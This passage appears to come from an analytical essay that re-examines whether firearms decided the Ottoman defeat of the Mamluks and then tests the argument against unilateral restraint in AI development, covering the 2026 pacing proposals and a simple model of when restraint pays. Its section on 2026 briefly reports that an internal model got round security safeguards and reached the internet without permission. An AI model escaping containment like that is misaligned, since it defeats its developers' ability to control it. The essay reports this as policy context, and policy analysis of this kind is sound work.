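According to Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan, Tumanbay hid heavy cannon under the sand and planned for his cavalry to lure the Ottomans in front of them with hit-and-run attacks. The trap depended on secrecy, but Selim found out about it. He had sent spies to Egypt disguised as caravan traders, and his officers questioned prisoners. Ibn Zunbul adds that Janbirdi betrayed the plan in a letter to Khayrbak. Historians disagree about when Janbirdi changed sides, and Ibn Zunbul is a poor witness, but Selim could have learned enough without Janbirdi. One of Tumanbay's own spies confessed after the battle that he had entered the Ottoman camp twice, first as a date seller and then as a cheese seller.

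While part of Selim's army made feints in front of the guns, he led cavalry round behind the Muqattam hills and attacked the Mamluk camp from the side. Tumanbay tried to turn his cannon to face them, but the guns were too heavy and too deep in the sand. Sinan Pasha then advanced with the Janissaries. Tumanbay led a charge at what he took to be Selim's position and killed Sinan Pasha, apparently mistaking him for the sultan, before retreating towards Cairo.

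Some details of Ridaniya contradict the usual picture of Mamluk horsemen facing Ottoman guns. When the Mamluks attacked Sinan Pasha's wing, they used guns, and the Ottomans drove them off with swords. Irwin argues that Tumanbay's faith in artillery had made him too passive, and compares him with the Earl of Warwick, whose fixed guns cost his army its mobility at the second Battle of St Albans in 1461. The Grand Master of the Hospitallers at Rhodes reported another reason for Tumanbay's flight, a rising by North Africans in Cairo. Ottoman losses in the battle were again heavy.

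### How far firearms explain the defeats

Ayalon's verdict fits Ridaniya badly. The Mamluks had plenty of cannon there, and they lost because the Ottomans knew where the cannon were and went round them. Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan still accept his view that the Mamluk soldiers refused handguns, but they credit the Ottoman victories to intelligence and the sultan's authority as well as to firearms. They find that intelligence was the main reason the Ottomans won at Ridaniya.

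Fuess's view is more convincing for Marj Dabiq, where the Ottomans had many more guns and a tested way of protecting them. It explains less about Ridaniya, where Tumanbay had copied the Ottomans' equipment but Selim used his better. Ridaniya is still not a fair test of what guns could have done for the Mamluks, because Tumanbay had to assemble his artillery in the few months after the loss of Syria. An army that had trained with field guns for twenty years might have placed them where they could be turned.

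Irwin's emphasis on numbers explains Marj Dabiq better than Ridaniya, where a captured spy said that Tumanbay had about 30,000 horsemen, roughly as many as Venier reported for Selim. Irwin also separates the wagon fort from firearms more sharply than the Ottomans did. Archers could defend the carts too, as he says, but the Ottomans mounted cannon on theirs, and the carts mattered largely because they gave gunners time to reload their slow-firing weapons.

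In *War-Winning Weapons?* (2013), the historian Agoston asks how far firearms decided the most famous Ottoman victories from 1453 to 1526. Chiang, in *Muskets Made the Ottoman State?*, quotes his answer that firearms "seldom decided the outcome of military engagements". By Chiang's summary, Agoston thinks that greater firepower won Marj Dabiq, and that the Ottomans won Ridaniya because defectors revealed the Mamluk plan. He also stresses that the Ottomans had the money and organisation to consistently bring more men and guns than their enemies. Mehmed II lost at Belgrade in 1456 despite having 50,000 men and some of the best guns of the time. The force that defeated him numbered 28,000, mostly ill-equipped peasants.

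The evidence best supports a different explanation for each battle. At Marj Dabiq, guns and carts together gave Selim a centre that the Mamluk cavalry could not break. His army had been losing, but this centre kept it in the battle until the Mamluk army collapsed. At Ridaniya, he won mainly by manoeuvre. There is no good evidence that either result would have changed if the royal mamluks had dismounted and carried handguns.

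### The Safavids' second chance

The Safavids had faced the same methods two years earlier, in August 1514, when Selim fought Shah Ismail at Chaldiran, north of Lake Van. According to Chiang, Ismail's army had no firearms. Selim also had far more men, and the Safavids made serious tactical mistakes. Their cavalry could not get through the wagon fort, which they had never faced before.

Ismail lost the battle and most of eastern Anatolia, but he kept his throne. He withdrew to the Iranian plateau and devastated the land in the Ottomans' path, which kept them away. Selim's army was also unreliable, since the Janissaries mutinied soon after the battle and again in their winter quarters.

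The Safavids then copied the Ottoman gun carts that had beaten them. Some of the carts had fallen into the River Araks during the war, and Ismail ordered fifty built on the same model. In 1528 his successor, Tahmasp, defeated the Uzbeks with a line of 700 carts and only four cannon, which gives some support to Irwin's view that the carts were valuable in themselves. By then the method had also reached India, where Babur, the first Mughal emperor, won the battle of Panipat in 1526 with chained carts arranged in the Ottoman style. Agoston describes the Safavids as the main counterweight to Ottoman power in the region for the next two hundred years.

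The Mamluks had more guns at Marj Dabiq than the Safavids had at Chaldiran, and Tumanbay copied the carts much faster than Ismail's successors put theirs to use. But Fuess points out that the Mamluks had no high mountains to retreat behind. They lost Syria within weeks and were defending their own capital 151 days after Marj Dabiq, whereas fourteen years passed between Chaldiran and Tahmasp's victory. A defeated mamluk army was also unusually hard to rebuild, because the Ottomans could block the supply of recruits.

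Geography does not fully excuse al-Ghawri, who had two years after Chaldiran to prepare. Rumours of an Ottoman attack by land or sea were common in Cairo, but he prepared for the attack by sea and went to Marj Dabiq without armed carts. He made a serious mistake about which threat to meet and how, but he was casting, buying and moving guns when he made it.

Hungary's defeat also counts against treating firearms as the key to survival. Both sides used them extensively at Mohács in 1526, and the medieval kingdom of Hungary still collapsed after the Ottoman victory. Of these three opponents, only the one that Chiang describes as having no firearms in its first great battle survived.

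## The argument against giving up AI alone

As a warning about AI, the story of the Mamluks becomes an argument in five steps:

1. A state, the Mamluk Sultanate, chose to forgo a decisive technology.
2. Its rival, the Ottoman Empire, did not.
3. The rival conquered it for that reason.
4. AI is similar to firearms in the respects that matter.
5. Unilateral restraint in AI is therefore ruinous.

The history gives this argument little support. The sultans did not choose restraint, and guns helped decide only one of the two battles. Even if Ayalon had been right about the refusal and its effect, one conquest would show only that restraint can be ruinous. The Safavids kept their throne even though they faced the Ottomans at Chaldiran without firearms.

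Nobody appears to have published this argument using the Mamluks and firearms as the example. An essay on the forum LessWrong uses the Mamluks, slave-soldiers who seized power from their masters, as a model of an AI takeover. But several authors make the general argument against unilateral restraint without mentioning the Mamluks, so it needs an answer even if the Mamluk history doesn't support it.

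### The argument without the Mamluks

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat.

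Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applies this to the United States. Leavy sees two ways to win the race: produce the free, downloadable model that everyone else builds on, or be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A slowdown would hinder both, and China already leads in downloadable models. He is attacking a plan by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who shares much of his worry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic had also argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules that govern it.

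All these versions assume that falling behind would be very harmful. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. The Ottoman victories give Bauschard some support, since Selim had more men and better intelligence as well as more guns.

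Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to outweigh all those other factors. The comparison with firearms is weakest here, because guns did not become harder for their owners to control as they improved. The power that makes falling behind in AI harmful may also make developing it dangerous.

### Two weaker lessons

The Mamluk case could still support the more modest claim that one party's refusal does not stop others. The Ottomans did not depend on the Mamluks for guns, so a sultan in Cairo would not have slowed them by giving up his own. But this shows only that restraint may be useless, not that it is ruinous.

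The argument may also apply less well to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (that is, to train their own models on the outputs of), and weaker models and algorithms to steal. *America First*, a 2026 Substack essay, makes a similar suggestion but describes it as speculation. It proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. Without that measurement, we do not know how much progress Chinese developers would still make if the Americans slowed down.

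Another modest lesson is that elites block innovations that threaten their rank, and the killing of the black gunmen in 1498 is reasonable evidence for it. The philosopher Max More made a similar accusation about AI in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), comparing people who want to prevent machines smarter than humans with dominant companies that try to suppress disruptive products.

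The accusation does not fit the recent calls for a slowdown very well, because many of them come from chief scientists and founders of AI companies, who owe their position to the technology. They could still benefit from rules that hold back smaller competitors, so their motives deserve some suspicion. But a mamluk could dislike gunmen and still be right about guns, and these motives likewise do not settle whether restraint is wise.

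### Joy and Maas in defence of restraint

More was replying to Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) argued for relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He was concerned with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. These technologies might copy themselves, and anyone with the knowledge might be able to use them for mass destruction without scarce materials such as uranium. Joy considered defences against them, but thought the defences would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

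Joy's proposal was mainly for coordinated restraint, because he hoped humanity would agree on what to give up. He knew this would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, since companies were developing these technologies for profit and their civilian and military uses were hard to separate. He expected resistance from people worried about privacy and trade secrets.

In his best example of success, however, the United States acted unilaterally, giving up the development of biological weapons without preconditions. By Joy's account, it realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so it was safer without them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly continued its own programme, but this did not ruin the United States, which had nuclear weapons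 to deter an attack and so lost little by giving up biological ones. A country that gave up its most important military technology would take a much greater risk.

More did not believe that relinquishment could work. He put the chance of a worldwide agreement at practically zero, and thought that a partial one would disarm responsible people and leave dangerous abilities to everyone else. He wrote that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament." He also objected that delay could mean more deaths, since the same technologies might cure diseases. But he accepted that developers could give up particular dangerous methods where safer ones existed.

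In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks pessimists such as More underestimate how often restraint has succeeded. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed. Unfinished projects get little attention, and later observers tend to assume they would never have worked.

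The choice of the Mamluks as an example may reflect selection bias, because a state that declines a weapon and suffers nothing leaves no famous defeat to explain. Maas's list includes a case with the opposite outcome, a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Concluding from Japan that restraint is safe would also be a mistake, because Japan had no neighbour like Selim on a land frontier. The Japanese example may need the same checking as Ayalon's, since the shoguns restricted guns more than they abolished them.

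Maas's list does not show that restraint is usually safe. Some of his cases are accidental delays, such as the late introduction of the flying shuttle in weaving, and he acknowledges that governments abandoned some projects because they seemed unworkable or too expensive. He also explains that AI is a hard case because it earns money at every stage and has many developers. Unilateral restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had no profitable uses along the way, and belonged to a single institution.

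### When restraint alone pays

More stated the basic trade-off in words: relinquishment is the rational choice if it greatly reduces the odds of an enormous loss and costs little. A small model makes this more precise. Restraint by one party pays only if

**fall in the probability of disaster × size of the disaster > loss from falling behind**

Suppose the disaster has a size of 100 and the loss from falling behind is 40. Restraint then pays if it reduces the probability of disaster by more than 0.4. All the numbers in this table are illustrative and do not estimate the actual risks of AI:

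| Case | Fall in probability | Expected gain | Loss from falling behind | Does restraint pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reduction in risk | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Smaller reduction in risk | 0.2 | 20 | 40 | No |
| Guns | About 0 | About 0 | 40 | No |
| One of two equally risky developers stops | 0.21 | 21 | 40 | No |
| Both developers stop | 0.51 | 51 | 0 | Yes |
| The safer developer stops and a riskier one takes its place | −0.2 | −20 | 40 | No |

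For guns, the fall in risk was near zero, because the Mamluks could not have prevented any great disaster by refusing them. Restraint would have been a mistake even if the loss had been much smaller than 40. We can therefore learn very little from the Mamluk case about a technology that might itself cause a disaster.

The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, a fall of just over 0.04 would be enough. This is why people who fear human extinction from AI will accept a large loss for a small reduction in risk. More objected that Joy was repeating Pascal's Wager, in which the threat of infinite punishment makes belief in God the best bet however weak the evidence. The objection has some force, because a big enough disaster can seem to justify almost any sacrifice. But restraint that doesn't change the probability of the disaster isn't justified,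 however large the disaster would be.

The best reply to unilateral restraint is that the risk may stay the same if a rival keeps racing. If two developers each have an independent 30 percent chance of causing the disaster, the probability that at least one causes it is 51 percent when both continue and 30 percent when one stops. That reduction is worth 21, which is less than a loss of 40. If both stop, the probability falls to zero and neither falls behind, but they give up the benefits of the technology, which the table leaves out.

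Restraint can even increase the risk if the more careful developer is the one that stops. Roger Dearnaley makes this point in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company develops it quickly itself, but only 60 percent if someone else does. On those estimates, stopping would double the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 percent. The weakness of this reasoning is that every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, none will stop.

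Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, however, argue that if Chinese developers depend on American models, an American slowdown reduces the risk from both countries and shrinks the American lead less than it otherwise would. Much of the dispute over unilateral restraint is therefore about how rivals would respond, and the Mamluk case provides no evidence about that for AI.

### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which gathered 1,386 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that its abilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They accepted that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international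 effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier together.

Anthropic had set a similar condition in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, a unilateral step that need not slow the company much.

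In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI had delayed training in September because one of its internal models had got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage.

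Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay set Anthropic back the full six weeks, it would use up about 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead. That is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic would still be ahead of the Chinese developers.

The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, since Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate covers only the delay, not the value of better security or alignment, which was Anthropic's stated purpose.

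Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model, that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two.

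Some critics therefore think Anthropic is giving up far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

Whatever its value, the delay is very different from the refusal in Ayalon's story, which lasted more than sixty years. Anthropic is delaying one stage of its work for weeks while continuing the rest, and it intends to resume that stage. A leader that pauses for less time than its lead can expect to remain ahead, so its loss is small. The loss from a permanent refusal is not limited in this way, and a party that is already behind has no lead to protect it during a pause. Even if Ayalon's story were entirely accurate, it would be poor evidence against a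 short delay by a leader.

A longer slowdown is harder to defend as a unilateral policy. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would be unilateral only at the beginning, and how much of its lead the United States lost would depend on how quickly it recognised that the talks had failed.

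Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, doubts that such an agreement could hold. Inspectors can examine a nuclear programme's centrifuges but cannot inspect an AI model in the same way, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a freeze it could not verify. He prefers limits that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force. That limit may still be a disadvantage, because human approval takes time and a commander facing faster weapons might want to drop it. But where a limit does benefit whoever adopts it, as Joy believed the American renunciation of biological weapons did, the argument against acting alone no longer applies.
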